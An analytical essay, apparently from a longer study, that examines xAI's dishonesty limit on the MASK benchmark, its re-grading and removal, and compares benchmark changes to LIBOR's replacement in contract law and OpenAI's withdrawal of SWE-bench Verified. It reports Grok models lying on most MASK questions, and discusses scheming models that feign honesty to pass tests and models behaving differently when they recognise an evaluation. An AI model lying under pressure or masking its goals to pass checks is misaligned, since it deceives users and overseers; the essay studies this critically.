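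Grok 4 Fast followed in September. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that the model lied on 47% of questions with reasoning on, when it worked through a problem before answering, and on 63% with reasoning off. Customers could use either setting. When xAI added an instruction to answer truthfully, the rates fell to 21% and 54%, so the model still exceeded 50% with reasoning off. But the prompt xAI deployed did not include this instruction, although the framework had stated that xAI directly instructs its models not to deceive. The card is inconsistent on this point, since an earlier passage says xAI implemented the instruction. xAI advised developers who needed truthful answers to turn reasoning on and add the instruction themselves.

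The next model passed in both settings. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) reports 49% with reasoning and 46% without, and the limit, as written, applies to the rate on MASK. The 49% is weaker evidence of how often the model would lie on other questions of the same kind. With 1,000 questions, the 95% margin is about 3 points either way, so the rate on such questions could well be above 50%. Sampling error of that size could not have brought 71.9% or 63% under the limit.

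On 30 December, xAI (2025) reissued the document as its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework and stated that it complied with California's SB 53. It repeated the limit word for word.

### The test changes and the limit goes

The test first changed while the limit was still in force. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, reports a dishonesty rate of 27% on "a modified version of the MASK dataset". xAI did not describe the modification. It compared the 27% with 43% for Grok 4, the figure it had reported the previous August on the original test. Either the modification happened to leave Grok 4's score unchanged, or the comparison mixes scores from two versions of the test.

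xAI thought the improvement might come from better instruction-following. Yet it blamed the same trait for making Grok 4.20 more willing to obey system prompts that encourage misuse. MASK also gives models instructions through system prompts, so better instruction-following could as easily have raised the rate. Grok 4.20 could also run as several cooperating agents, and for that version xAI reported no MASK result, because the test's prompts interfered with the agents' own instructions. xAI therefore deployed one version on the strength of a modified test and the other without a score, at a time when its criterion for deployment was a rate on MASK.

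xAI dropped the limit on 30 June 2026, when it put into effect a new framework that neither mentions MASK nor sets a numerical limit on dishonesty (xAI, 2026). Instead, xAI will release a model only if it determines that the "systemic risks" are acceptable, based on the scale and probability of harm, the safeguards, and the reliability of the tests. Much of this vocabulary comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so xAI may have rewritten the framework to fit the code rather than because of MASK.

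xAI published its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) two weeks later, on 14 July. It reports a dishonesty rate of 0.67% on a test called MASK-Rectified. xAI described the figure as a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". xAI published its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) on 12 August and revised it five days later. The revision lists MASK among the corrected results, but the list doesn't include the earlier figure. The corrected rate is 1.90%. Microsoft's *Grok 4.3*, a catalogue page for customers, refers to an xAI model card for that model, so there may be another result from the months in between.

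| Date of card | Model and setting | Test | Dishonesty rate | Limit in force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Grok 4 | MASK | 43% | Yes |
| 26 August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | MASK | 71.9% | Yes |
| 19 September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, reasoning on | MASK | 47% | Yes |
| 19 September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, reasoning off | MASK | 63% | Yes |
| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1, reasoning on | MASK | 49% | Yes |
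| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1, reasoning off | MASK | 46% | Yes |
| 7 April 2026 | Grok 4.20, single agent | Modified MASK | 27% | Yes |
| 14 July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% | No |
| 17 August 2026 (revised) | Grok 4.6 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% | No |

The dates don't support the conclusion that xAI re-graded the test in order to pass it. When the first MASK-Rectified score appeared, the framework no longer had a limit to meet. The April result is more open to question, because the limit still applied and nobody outside xAI knew how the test had changed. Even then, xAI had no obvious need to cheat, since Grok 4.1 had already narrowly passed on the original test.

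### What the re-grading changes

Under the new rule, an answer is not a lie if the model is "obviously (model-aware) role-playing, rather than asserting a genuine belief". There is a good case for this, since someone who asks for a speech by a fictional swindler isn't deceived by the false statements in it. xAI's Grok 4 card defines lying as "knowingly making false statements intended to be received as true", which doesn't cover an actor's lines. If the original grader counted such answers as lies, correcting it is the same kind of repair as METR's removal of faulty tasks. Such grading would also explain part of Grok Code Fast 1's score, since a model trained to do almost anything it is asked will usually play the part it is given.

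But MASK creates much of its pressure by giving the model a role. In the thalidomide example, the model knows it is playing a spokesman, but the journalist sees only the answer, and the model intends the journalist to believe it. By xAI's definition that is a lie. Whether MASK-Rectified still counts it as one depends on what "obviously" means. If the role-play has to be obvious to the person reading the answer, the spokesman's denial still counts as a lie and the new rule is an improvement. If the model only has to know it is playing a role, the rule could excuse most of the lies the test was built to catch. The term "model-aware" suggests the second meaning, but xAI has not published the grader's instructions.

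xAI also had a stake in the result. Ren and colleagues wrote the original rule, and they had no model to sell. xAI wrote the new one, applied it to its own models and decided how much to disclose. It has made mistakes in its own testing before, and has owned up to them. In the Grok 4.1 card it admitted that its earlier results on refusing harmful requests, supposedly in several languages, covered only the English prompts. That counts in xAI's favour as far as candour goes, but outsiders could not have found the error from the published scores.

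The missing evidence would be cheap to produce. Let *R* be the number of answers that the original grader counts as lies and the new grader excuses as role-play. On the same answers,

original rate − rectified rate = R / N

xAI could take the answers that Grok 4 gave in August 2025, if it kept them, and run the new grader over them. Grok 4 lied on about 430 of 1,000 questions under the original rule. If the new grader excuses 400 of these, Grok 4's rectified rate is 3%, and most of the apparent progress from 43% to 0.67% comes from the grading. If it excuses 30, the rectified rate is 40%, and Grok 4.5 really is far more honest. Scoring Grok 4.5's answers with the original grader would check the same thing from the other end. Outsiders could then read a sample of the excused answers and judge whether a listener would have been fooled.

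The questions may have changed as well, since xAI calls the new dataset "derived from MASK". A rate of 0.67% on 1,000 questions would be 6.7 lies, so xAI must have used a different number of questions or averaged several runs. A fair comparison would keep the same questions and change only the grader.

Rescoring could also bring xAI's earlier releases below 50%. For Grok Code Fast 1 to fall below that level, at least 220 of its 719 lies (about 31%) would have to be obvious role-play. For Grok 4 Fast with reasoning off, the figure is 131 of 630 (21%). Neither is implausible. Such a result would be good evidence that the models were less deceptive than they looked, but it would not change what the promise required in 2025, when MASK had only the original grading rule.

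### Whether the coding model broke the promise

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, noted that the rate for Grok Code Fast 1 was above the limit and that xAI had not directly acknowledged violating its framework. The post described xAI's reasons for the release as excuses. Doubts about editions do not help xAI here, because it used the test it had named, six days after the date on the framework, by the method it had used for Grok 4. The rate is 71.9% under both the fixed-edition and current-edition readings.

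xAI's stated defence is an argument from purpose: the limit exists to prevent loss of control, and a weak coding model that few people chat with poses little risk of that. The point about weakness has some force. The point about coding is less convincing. A coding agent edits files and runs commands, often with nobody checking each step, so a tendency to deceive could matter more there than in conversation. xAI also acknowledged in the card that customers could use the model as a general-purpose chat model, and gave this as its reason for running the tests. In any case, as in *Wood v. Capita*, purpose can't rewrite a clear trigger. The limit applied to "system deployment", with no exception for coding.

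The critics' other main point supports xAI's defence. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that MASK was a poor proxy from the start. It said the most worrying model would have its own goals but behave honestly so that people would trust and deploy it, and such a model would do well on MASK. On this view, the test mainly catches models that put helpfulness ahead of honesty. xAI had conceded part of this in the framework, warning that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. If MASK is such a poor measure of loss-of-control risk, xAI could reply that failing it is not strong evidence of that risk.

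That reply goes too far. Passing the test is weak evidence of safety, because a scheming model would also pass, but failing it shows that the model will say things it believes are false when someone gives it a reason to. An operator who relies on a model's reports about its own work would want to know that. A poor proxy is a reason to add better tests or to replace the limit openly, and xAI had written that it planned to add thresholds on other benchmarks.

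xAI had a stronger defence that it did not use in the card. In the framework's last section, it wrote that for a particular "type of release", the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". A coding model is arguably a type of release. xAI could also argue that the limit was only ever one factor among several, because the framework describes thresholds that xAI "may utilize".

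Such a broad reading of the clause would let xAI release any model it expected to be useful, so the limit would never require anything. Section 203 of the Restatement weighs against a reading that leaves a term without effect. xAI's example also suggests a narrower reading, in which a model that is dangerous in cyberattacks might go to trusted parties if it would help defenders more than attackers. But xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 to end users through partners and its own paid interface, and did not report weighing the benefits against the MASK result. The better reading is that the release broke the promise, although the clause gives xAI a respectable argument.

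### Reading doubts against the drafter

Section 206, which favors interpreting ambiguous wording against whoever supplied it, gives the critics some support. The usual justification is that the drafter is better placed to notice an ambiguity and may have left it in on purpose.

But the rule is weaker than it sounds. In *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019), an employer had written an arbitration clause that didn't make clear whether employees could bring claims as a group. The US Supreme Court refused to resolve the doubt against the employer. Chief Justice Roberts explained that the rule applies only after a court has failed to discover what the parties meant, so it couldn't establish the actual consent that federal arbitration law required. Other American courts still use the rule in ordinary contract cases, usually as a last resort.

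Grok Code Fast 1 clearly fails the "less than 1 out of 2" limit with a rate of 71.9%, so there is no need for the last resort of reading ambiguity against xAI. That rule matters more for Grok 4 Fast, because "system" could mean the model in every setting that customers can select, or only in the setting xAI recommends. The model fails under the first reading, at 63%, and passes under the second, at 47%. Averaging the two settings equally gives 55%, also a failure. xAI didn't specify which reading is right, though it could have done so in half a sentence. Reading the ambiguity against xAI means that every setting it sells has to pass.

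The same approach applies to the modified test of April 2026. "MASK" might mean the published test or whatever version xAI currently runs. One small piece of evidence for the published test is that xAI's framework links to the second version of the MASK paper, while most of its links to other papers specify no version. Whoever copied the link may not have chosen that version deliberately. But a reader in December 2025 could look up the published test and could not have known about xAI's modification, so section 206 supports reading "MASK" as the published test. On that reading, xAI never reported the score that its criterion required for Grok 4.20. The model may well have passed, since 27% is well below 50%.

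### Conduct as evidence of what the limit meant

xAI might instead point to its own behaviour. Under section 202(4) of the Restatement, where an agreement calls for repeated performance, courts give great weight to how the parties actually performed it. If one side has always delivered on the fifth of the month and the other has always accepted it, "early in the month" probably includes the fifth. xAI released two models with rates above the limit in the framework's first month or so and treated neither release as a violation. It then reissued the limit unchanged. That pattern suggests a company that regarded 50% as a guide.

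But the rule applies only if the other side knows about the performance, has a chance to object, and doesn't. Otherwise a company could loosen any promise by breaking it a few times. A public promise has no other side in this sense, and the nearest substitute, the critics who read model cards, did object. Even in a real contract, a court may find that the other side waived the breaches it tolerated, without changing what the promise means, so the promise binds again once the other side insists on it.

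xAI's conduct doesn't all point one way either. It measured dishonesty for each of these models and published results that embarrassed it. Both settings of Grok 4.1 then came in under 50%, the higher of them by a single point. That may be luck, but it is also what one would expect from a company that was taking the limit seriously by November.

English courts would not admit this evidence at all. In *Whitworth Street Estates v. Miller* (1970), Lord Reid objected that if later conduct could affect interpretation, a contract might mean one thing when signed and another a year later. The objection is stronger for a public safety promise than for most contracts. People outside the company have only the text, and if the company's conduct can change its meaning, they have to follow every release to know what the company has promised.

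### How much judgement xAI could use

Several of xAI's defences depend on its own discretion. It wrote that it regularly evaluates whether its benchmarks are adequate and reliable, and under the June 2026 framework it decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. When a contract lets one side make a decision that affects the other, courts seldom make that decision themselves, but they do check how it was made.

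The leading English case is *Braganza v. BP Shipping* (2015). Renford Braganza, the chief engineer of a BP tanker, disappeared in the Atlantic in 2009. His contract provided a death benefit unless, in the company's opinion, his own wilful act had caused his death. BP concluded that he had probably killed himself and refused to pay his widow. The UK Supreme Court ruled for her by three to two. Lady Hale reasoned that a party in BP's position has a conflict of interest, so the law implies a duty to decide in good faith and rationally. The party must consider relevant factors, ignore irrelevant ones, and not reach a conclusion that no reasonable decision-maker could reach. BP needed stronger evidence for such a serious and improbable finding. American law reaches similar results through the duty of good faith in section 205 of the Restatement.

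If the benefits clause did give xAI discretion to release Grok Code Fast 1, xAI's reasons would probably pass this test. The model's weaker hacking ability was relevant, and a reasonable company could think it outweighed a bad score on a benchmark with known faults. But xAI set aside a result about deception because the model was for agentic coding, without discussing whether deception does the most harm in agents. A court might call that a failure to consider something relevant. That question would be harder to decide than the dispute over the limit's wording.

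The re-grading also looks rational, since excluding role-play has an obvious justification. xAI's good faith is harder to assess without knowing why it made the change and what score the original grader would have given. If xAI had applied both graders, found a large gap and published only the lower figure, that would count against its good faith, but there is no evidence that it did so.

*Braganza* matters most for the June 2026 framework, because little else in it constrains xAI. Anyone could compare a published number with the old text's 50% limit, but now an outsider who thinks xAI released a dangerous model has to argue that xAI ignored something relevant or reached a conclusion no reasonable company could reach. The new approach could be stricter in practice, since xAI promises a safety margin and could refuse to release a model with an excellent MASK score, but outsiders could rarely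 show that xAI had been too lenient.

### A power to change the list

xAI's 2025 framework had a clause that seems intended for changing benchmarks. After describing MASK and a sycophancy test, xAI wrote that it "may revise this list of benchmarks periodically" as relevant new ones appeared. If xAI could replace MASK whenever it liked, perhaps it could also change the 50% limit or drop the numerical limit altogether.

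The text gives xAI less than that. The clause covers the list, which is under a heading on benchmarking. The limit comes later, under a heading on risk assessment, where the only change xAI mentions is adding further thresholds. The clause also applies only when relevant new benchmarks are created. A coding model with a bad score doesn't meet that condition, and xAI did not claim to be revising anything when it released Grok Code Fast 1. MASK-Rectified might have met the condition if it had arrived while the clause was in force.

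xAI could fairly answer that the number has to be able to move with the test, so if it may adopt a better test, it must be able to choose a new figure. That is right, but it supports a power to convert the limit and not a power to abolish it. If xAI had kept "less than 1 out of 2" and applied it to MASK-Rectified, where its models score below 2%, the limit would have survived in name and stopped nothing.

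xAI could use Grok 4.1 to convert the old limit to the new scale. With reasoning on, Grok 4.1 scored 49% on the original test, almost exactly the limit, so its score on MASK-Rectified would be a reasonable estimate of the equivalent limit there. If it scored 6%, the new limit would be about 6%, and both Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 would pass comfortably. If it scored 1%, Grok 4.5 would still pass at 0.67%, but Grok 4.6 would fail at 1.90%. Models differ in how much of their lying is role-play, so xAI should check the estimate against other models that scored close to the original limit, such as Grok 4 Fast at 47%.

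To remove the limit altogether, xAI needed the broader power it had also reserved, to adapt and update the framework itself. It used that power in June 2026 by issuing a new, dated document. That is the proper way to withdraw a promise one has kept the right to change, although a notice that the MASK limit had been removed would have made the change easier to see. The new document governs releases from its effective date, so it can't exempt models that xAI released the year before.

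## The end of LIBOR, and contracts that depended on it

xAI had no rule for converting its 50% limit when it changed its test, and Magic had none for the day LiveCodeBench ran out of fresh problems. Banks and investors faced the same gap when the London interbank offered rate, or LIBOR, came to an end. LIBOR was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from one another, and lenders used it to set the interest on many other debts. Congress found that more than $200 trillion of contracts used it and that many of them had no workable replacement, as the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* records.

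### How LIBOR worked and why it ended

*Standard Chartered PLC v Guaranty Nominees Ltd & Ors* (Flaux and Foxton, 2024), a High Court judgment on what one of these contracts still required, traces LIBOR to a 1969 loan to the Shah of Iran. From 1986 the British Bankers' Association published the rate, using a daily survey of between 11 and 18 banks. After 1998 each bank reported the rate at which it could borrow from other banks just before 11 a.m. If 15 banks replied, the association discarded the four highest and four lowest answers and averaged the other seven.

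A bank could answer the LIBOR survey without having borrowed anything, which made the rate easy to manipulate. During the financial crisis that began in 2007, banks were accused of adjusting their answers to look healthier or to profit from their own trades, and several paid large fines. Courts later overturned nearly all the convictions of individuals, but the survey did rely on judgement.

Manipulation alone might have been fixable, but banks had also largely stopped making each other the unsecured loans that LIBOR was meant to measure. In the first half of 2017, the transactions underlying three-month dollar LIBOR came to an estimated $500 million a day. The market underlying the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), the eventual American replacement, came to $754 billion a day. In July 2017 Andrew Bailey, head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), warned users not to rely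 on LIBOR indefinitely. The survey of banks used to set dollar LIBOR ended on 30 June 2023.

Most contracts had a backup, but it was designed for a brief interruption. If the rate failed to appear on the screen, someone would telephone a few banks and ask for quotes. That works when the publisher has a technical fault, but not when the banks have stopped quoting.

### Standard Chartered's perpetual shares

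In 2006 Standard Chartered, a London bank, raised $750 million by selling 7,500 preference shares at $100,000 each. The shares had no end date. They paid a fixed dividend of 6.409% a year until January 2017 and "1.51% plus Three Month LIBOR" after that. The bank could buy them back in 2017 and every ten years afterwards, but investors could never demand their money back.

The definition of LIBOR named a page on a financial data service. If the page was unavailable, the bank would ask four major London banks for quotations and average at least two of them. If that failed, it would average the rates of three New York banks. As a last resort, it would use the LIBOR "in effect" two business days before the dividend period. After LIBOR ended, no bank would supply the quotations.

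Standard Chartered asked investors to approve a new rate based on SOFR. The proposal won 67% of the votes cast but needed 75%. The bank then went to court, where a group of investment funds opposed it. *First English Judgment on LIBOR Transition* (2024), a note by the bank's solicitors, Slaughter and May, describes the case as the first in England and Wales on the effects of LIBOR's end.

The bank mainly argued that "LIBOR in effect" meant "a rate that is effectively LIBOR", which would have let it use a substitute under the last fallback. The judges, Flaux and Foxton, rejected this reading, though they were sympathetic to the result the bank wanted. A rate "in effect" on a given day is one in force on that day, and the bank's own prospectus used the phrase that way elsewhere. The bank's reading also left no reason for the other fallbacks to come first.

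Alternatively, the bank argued for an implied term, which is a term a court adds because the contract cannot work, or would obviously be incomplete, without it. The bank proposed a term requiring it to use a reasonable alternative rate, while the funds proposed one requiring the bank to buy back the shares as soon as the law allowed.

### When an English court will add a term

English judges are reluctant to add terms to a contract. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Marks and Spencer plc v BNP Paribas Services Trust Company (Jersey) Limited* (2015). Marks and Spencer, a retailer, ended an office lease on 24 January 2012, having already paid rent up to 24 March, and wanted the two months' rent back. The lease had no clause on refunds, and the court refused to imply one. A term must be necessary for the contract to work in a businesslike way, or so obvious that it goes without saying,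 and fairness alone is not enough. The lease worked without a refund clause, even if the result looked odd, and professionals had drafted it in detail.

An implied term must also be clear and cannot contradict what the parties wrote. Courts therefore normally decide what the express words mean before they consider implying any others, as Radcliffe Chambers (2019) explains.

The implied term in Standard Chartered passed this test because neither side thought the shares could work without some addition. Flaux and Foxton held that it was both necessary and obvious that, if the definition of LIBOR stopped working, dividends should follow "the reasonable alternative rate" on the date of each calculation. The parties had written three fallbacks, some of which could have given noticeably different figures from LIBOR, so they plainly wanted payments to continue. LIBOR was "a means to an end, not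 Holy Writ in itself", and its purpose was to keep the dividend in line with the cost of borrowing. LIBOR's publisher had changed the survey question in 1998 and widened the kinds of lending it covered in 2016, and the contracts had carried on.

The judges relied on an older distinction between what a contract entitles someone to and the procedure for working out the amount. In *Sudbrook Trading v Eggleton* (1983), a lease gave the tenants a right to buy the property at a price two valuers would set, but the valuation procedure broke down. The House of Lords held that the right survived and the court could work out the price itself. If the identity of the valuers had been essential to the bargain, the right would have failed too.

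The argument for a compulsory buy-back of the shares failed. A buy-back would have ended a perpetual investment because of an event neither side controlled. Making it compulsory contradicted the clause that let the bank alone decide whether to buy back the shares, and banking rules in 2006 did not allow such a requirement for shares of this class. The funds also struggled to say what dividend the bank would owe while it gathered the money.

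Standard Chartered's proposed term could have let the bank choose the rate, subject only to the *Braganza* duty to decide honestly and rationally. The judges changed the term to make reasonableness an objective question, with the court as final arbiter. On the same approach, a company that replaces its own safety test would have to show that the substitute is reasonable, not just that a rational company might have picked it.

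### An index that changed its ship

*The New Hydra* (2021), an earlier case that Flaux and Foxton used for support, is closer to a new edition of a benchmark. The owners of a ship of nearly 180,000 tonnes had hired it out at a daily rate based on a shipping index, plus 4% because the index assumed a ship of 172,000 tonnes. The publisher later changed the assumed ship to 180,000 tonnes, so adding 4% to the new index would have paid the owners twice for the extra size. The court implied a term that the adjustment should be reasonable for the new index.

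Under this approach, the company that made the pledge about Test T would use edition 2 but adjust the threshold, which differs from both the fixed-edition and current-edition readings. The company's model scored 46% on edition 1 and 58% on edition 2. If outside models that scored 50% on edition 1 score about 62% on edition 2, the threshold becomes 62% and the company's model is still below it. If those outside models score 55% on edition 2, the threshold becomes 55% and the company must pause.

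This reasoning is limited because a court implies such a term when the written one cannot be applied, and someone can usually still run edition 1. Magic's promise is the easier case, because its method can leave a tester with no fresh problems.

### The looser American rule

American courts start from section 204 of the Restatement. If the parties made a contract but did not agree on a term essential to their rights and duties, the court supplies one that "is reasonable in the circumstances". The missing term must still be essential, but the court doesn't have to find that the term it supplies was obvious or that the parties would have agreed to it.

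Justia's *Murr v. Midland National Life Ins. Co* (2014) summarises a case of this kind, in which an annuity contract gave no interest rate to use if the insurer stopped offering new certificates of the product. The plaintiff argued that the contract's plain language made the missing rate zero, or at least that the insurer's figure was unreasonable. The appeals court held that section 204 allowed the trial judge to supply a reasonable figure, and the insurer won.

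Speidel (1982), in *Restatement Second*, praised the rule's account of when a court may fill a gap in a contract, but found that it offered no method for choosing the term. *Oglebay Norton v. Armco*, a dispute over the price of shipping iron ore, shows the difficulty. The contract's price formula had failed and there was no single market price to replace it. According to *Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, the court split the difference and ordered the two chief executives to meet and mediate future prices. A judge asked to replace a broken AI benchmark would be closer to that court's position than to the High Court's in 2024. By then, regulators had already spent years choosing a successor to LIBOR.

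### Answers prepared in advance

Few LIBOR contracts ended up in court, because the industry and two legislatures had written answers beforehand.

The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), whose standard terms govern most derivatives, rewrote its definitions and offered a protocol that let firms amend their old contracts together. Both took effect on 25 January 2021, and more than 13,500 firms signed the protocol (Mondaq, *What the FCA's Announced Index Cessation Event Means for the 13,500+ Adherents*). According to the Federal Register's *Regulations Implementing the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act* (2023), the new terms applied if a LIBOR rate ceased or if the FCA found that it no longer represented its market, even if the rate was still being published.

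For dollar LIBOR, the first replacement was SOFR, adjusted for the length of the loan, plus a spread that Bloomberg published. ISDA also planned further steps in case a replacement became unavailable. Its *IBORs and RFRs Fallbacks Table* (2022) lists four steps for a Canadian rate. The parties start with Bloomberg's adjusted version of CORRA, Canada's overnight rate. If that is missing, they use CORRA itself, then an officially recommended rate, and finally the Bank of Canada's target rate. They add the same spread at every step, so they would not have to settle the difference in value again after a second failure.

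The American LIBOR Act of 2022 dealt with contracts that nobody had amended. If a contract had no usable fallback, the Federal Reserve's SOFR-based rate automatically replaced LIBOR unless someone with authority under the contract chose a replacement in time. Congress also voided clauses that required someone to poll banks. A contract that already named a workable replacement, such as the prime rate, kept it. Under the U.S. Code, the official replacement counts as a commercially substantial equivalent of LIBOR, and nobody may use the switch as a reason to stop performing or end the contract.

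British legislation from 2021 let the FCA change how a publisher calculated a critical benchmark, and the FCA ordered the publication of "synthetic" dollar LIBOR from July 2023. This rate was SOFR plus the ISDA spread, published under LIBOR's name. The FCA called it a fair approximation of what LIBOR would have been, but warned that it no longer represented the market LIBOR had measured. Standard Chartered used the synthetic rate to calculate dividends until publication ended in September 2024.

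### What the spread adjustment does

SOFR is lower than LIBOR in normal times. It measures overnight loans secured by US government debt, so it contains almost none of the risk that a bank will fail. A contract that swapped one for the other would cut every investor's income. ISDA's solution was to add the typical gap:

spread adjustment = median of (LIBOR − SOFR-based rate) over five years

For three-month dollar LIBOR this came to 0.26161 percentage points. Standard Chartered's dividend rate therefore became

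three-month SOFR + 0.26161% + 1.51%

Suppose three-month SOFR is 4%. The dividend rate is then 5.77161%, or about $5,772 a year on a $100,000 share. Without the adjustment, the dividend would be $5,510. Across all 7,500 shares, the difference is almost $2 million a year, which the bank would have kept at investors' expense only because the survey behind LIBOR ended.

The adjustment preserves the value only when the gap between LIBOR and SOFR is near its usual size. The table keeps SOFR at 4% and varies what LIBOR would have been.

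| Gap between LIBOR and SOFR | Yearly dividend with LIBOR | With SOFR plus the adjustment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 points, calm market | $5,610 | $5,772 | +$162 |
| 0.26 points, the five-year median | $5,772 | $5,772 | none |
| 0.80 points, banking crisis | $6,310 | $5,772 | −$538 |

An adjustment that moved with the market would be more exact, but it would need data from the same thinly traded market that had made LIBOR unreliable.

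The experts in the Standard Chartered case disagreed about who would gain. The bank's expert calculated that since 1998 the replacement would have been above LIBOR 83.9% of the time. The funds' expert went back to 1986, using US Treasury rates as a stand-in for SOFR, and found LIBOR higher 68.1% of the time. Flaux and Foxton thought the comparison from 1998 was fair, but they did not need to settle the disagreement, because both experts agreed that no available rate was closer to LIBOR, and the best available substitute could be reasonable without being exact.

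### Converting a threshold on an AI benchmark

A replacement AI benchmark needs the same kind of conversion, but there is much less data to base it on. ISDA's median summarised more than a thousand daily comparisons. For METR's revision of its time-horizon suite, the earlier table shows six models with scores on both editions.

LIBOR's gap over safer rates widened in a crisis and then narrowed again, usually within a year, so its past was a fair guide to its future. The gap between two editions of an AI benchmark instead depends on how capable the model is. METR's revision lowered the scores of older models and raised those of newer ones, and the median change was a rise of 9%. Raising a three-hour threshold by 9% gives 196 minutes, so GPT-5, at 214 minutes, would still cross it merely because the suite had changed.

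It works better to use the models on either side of the threshold. Let *T* be the old threshold, *a*₁ and *a*₂ the old scores of the models just below and above it, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ their new scores. Then

new threshold = b₁ + (b₂ − b₁) × (T − a₁)/(a₂ − a₁)

GPT-5 went from 138 minutes to 214, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 to 320. For a threshold of 180 minutes,

214 + (320 − 214) × (180 − 138)/(289 − 138) ≈ 243 minutes

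So three hours on the original suite corresponds to about four hours on the revised one, and both models stay on the same side as before. The figure is rough because it depends on two models whose scores are uncertain.

AI companies have one advantage over bankers, who could not go back and ask the 2006 panel what it would have charged. A tester can run an old model on a new benchmark if the developer still offers the model. The Federal Reserve did something comparable by estimating what SOFR would have been before it was first published in April 2018. The industry needed those estimates to have five years of comparisons by 2021.

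But an error matters more in a safety threshold than in a dividend. The committee that recommended SOFR expected its differences from LIBOR to average out over the life of a long loan, and Standard Chartered's shares might last forever, so errors in their dividends could average out too. If a converted safety threshold is too high, the company releases a model it had promised to hold back, and an overcautious decision about the next model doesn't undo that. When the data support more than one conversion, the company should use the one that gives the lowest threshold.

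### A fallback clause for a safety framework

Had the company behind the Test T pledge thought about this in advance, it might have added:

> If the maintainers withdraw Test T, or the evaluator named below finds that it no longer measures the capability it was meant to measure, we will use the first workable test on the attached list. If none is workable, the evaluator will choose a test within 60 days. The evaluator will set the new threshold at the score equivalent to 50% on edition 1, based on models tested on both, and will choose the lower figure if there is doubt. Until the evaluator publishes the threshold, we will treat any new model as having scored above 50%.

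A benchmark rarely disappears, so the trigger includes a finding that the test has lost its meaning. Anyone could still run SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, after OpenAI had withdrawn it. The company that made the commitment doesn't make this finding, because it could use it to escape a test on which its next model was about to score too high. For LIBOR, the finding was up to the FCA, which had no stake in any of the contracts. No regulator does this for AI benchmarks, so the framework has to name someone. An evaluator that the company pays is a weaker check than the FCA was.

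The company writes the list of substitutes itself, which seems acceptable if it does so when it makes the promise, because it doesn't yet know which test will favour its future models. ISDA benefited from similar timing. Its members chose the five-year median in a consultation that reported in November 2019. Paul, Weiss' *LIBOR Cessation* explains that Bloomberg then fixed the figures on 5 March 2021, the day the FCA announced LIBOR's end. Dollar contracts switched two years later, and by then nobody could reopen the formula on the grounds that the market had moved against them. A company could likewise run a few reference models on every test on its list from the first day, before developers retire those models.

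Companies would resist the last sentence of the clause, because it means an outside body's decision about a test could hold up a release. For a small company like Magic, even a 60-day delay might be expensive. But the alternatives in the LIBOR cases were not attractive. One of the funds' proposals would have frozen the dividend at the last published LIBOR, and the judges objected that this could leave the dividend wholly out of touch with the market. Relying on the last valid test result has the same fault, because that result belongs to an older model.

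A compromise like synthetic LIBOR is possible if people can still run the old test. The company could keep using it for a fixed period, with a lower threshold to allow for its faults, while the evaluator works out the conversion. In Britain, synthetic dollar LIBOR lasted 15 months, and the FCA set the end date in advance so that nobody could treat it as permanent.

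## OpenAI's withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, in 2024 with the researchers who had made an earlier one, and used the scores as evidence of how dangerous its models were. In February 2026 it told other developers to stop reporting them. OpenAI had never published a threshold on the test, so no promise lost its meaning and there was nothing to convert the way bankers converted LIBOR. But OpenAI had already rated several models partly on this test, and those ratings were now less well supported.

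### The risk level OpenAI wanted to detect

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) rated models low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. It would deploy a model only if the rating with safeguards in place was medium or below. One category was model autonomy, the ability to act without supervision, which a model would need to copy itself out of the company's control, improve itself or acquire resources.

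A model rated low for autonomy could take single steps when told to. One rated medium could reliably chain actions and acquire resources, or could carry out "well-specified coding tasks" on a small or artificial codebase. One rated high could do the kind of open-ended, novel machine-learning work on a real codebase that would bring self-improvement significantly closer.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, looked like a good way to detect the medium level. Each task comes from an issue that developers had reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own change. The grader then runs hidden tests, some to check that the change fixes the problem and others that it breaks nothing else. The change has to pass them all.

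OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original test. Three developers judged each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any one of them found a serious fault. That removed 68.3% of the tasks, most often because the hidden tests might reject a correct solution. OpenAI chose 500 of the roughly 540 that remained. GPT-4o, its leading model at the time, scored 33.2% on the new test, up from 16% on the original. Part of the rise came from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible ones.

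### How much depended on the score

OpenAI called SWE-bench "one of several evaluations tracking the Medium risk level" and warned that it covered only a narrow part of that level. OpenAI didn't say what score would make a model Medium, and it could deploy a Medium model anyway. Its commitment was therefore tied to the benchmark much more weakly than Magic's or xAI's.

In practice, though, the score could decide the rating. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (December 2024) rated o1 low on autonomy after four kinds of test, including SWE-bench Verified, where o1 scored 40.9%. A month later, OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* rated a smaller model medium and gave its SWE-bench Verified performance as the result that "elevates it to Medium".

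The two ratings are hard to reconcile. A model's score depends on its scaffold, the software through which it reads files, edits code and tries again. o3-mini scored 61% with OpenAI's internal tools but only 39% with a public scaffold called Agentless. The o3-mini card also lists o1 at 48%, with Agentless. On the same scaffold, then, the model OpenAI had rated low beat the one it rated medium by nine points. (OpenAI had stopped running 23 of the 500 tasks by then, but that could explain only about two points of o1's rise from 40.9% to 48%.)

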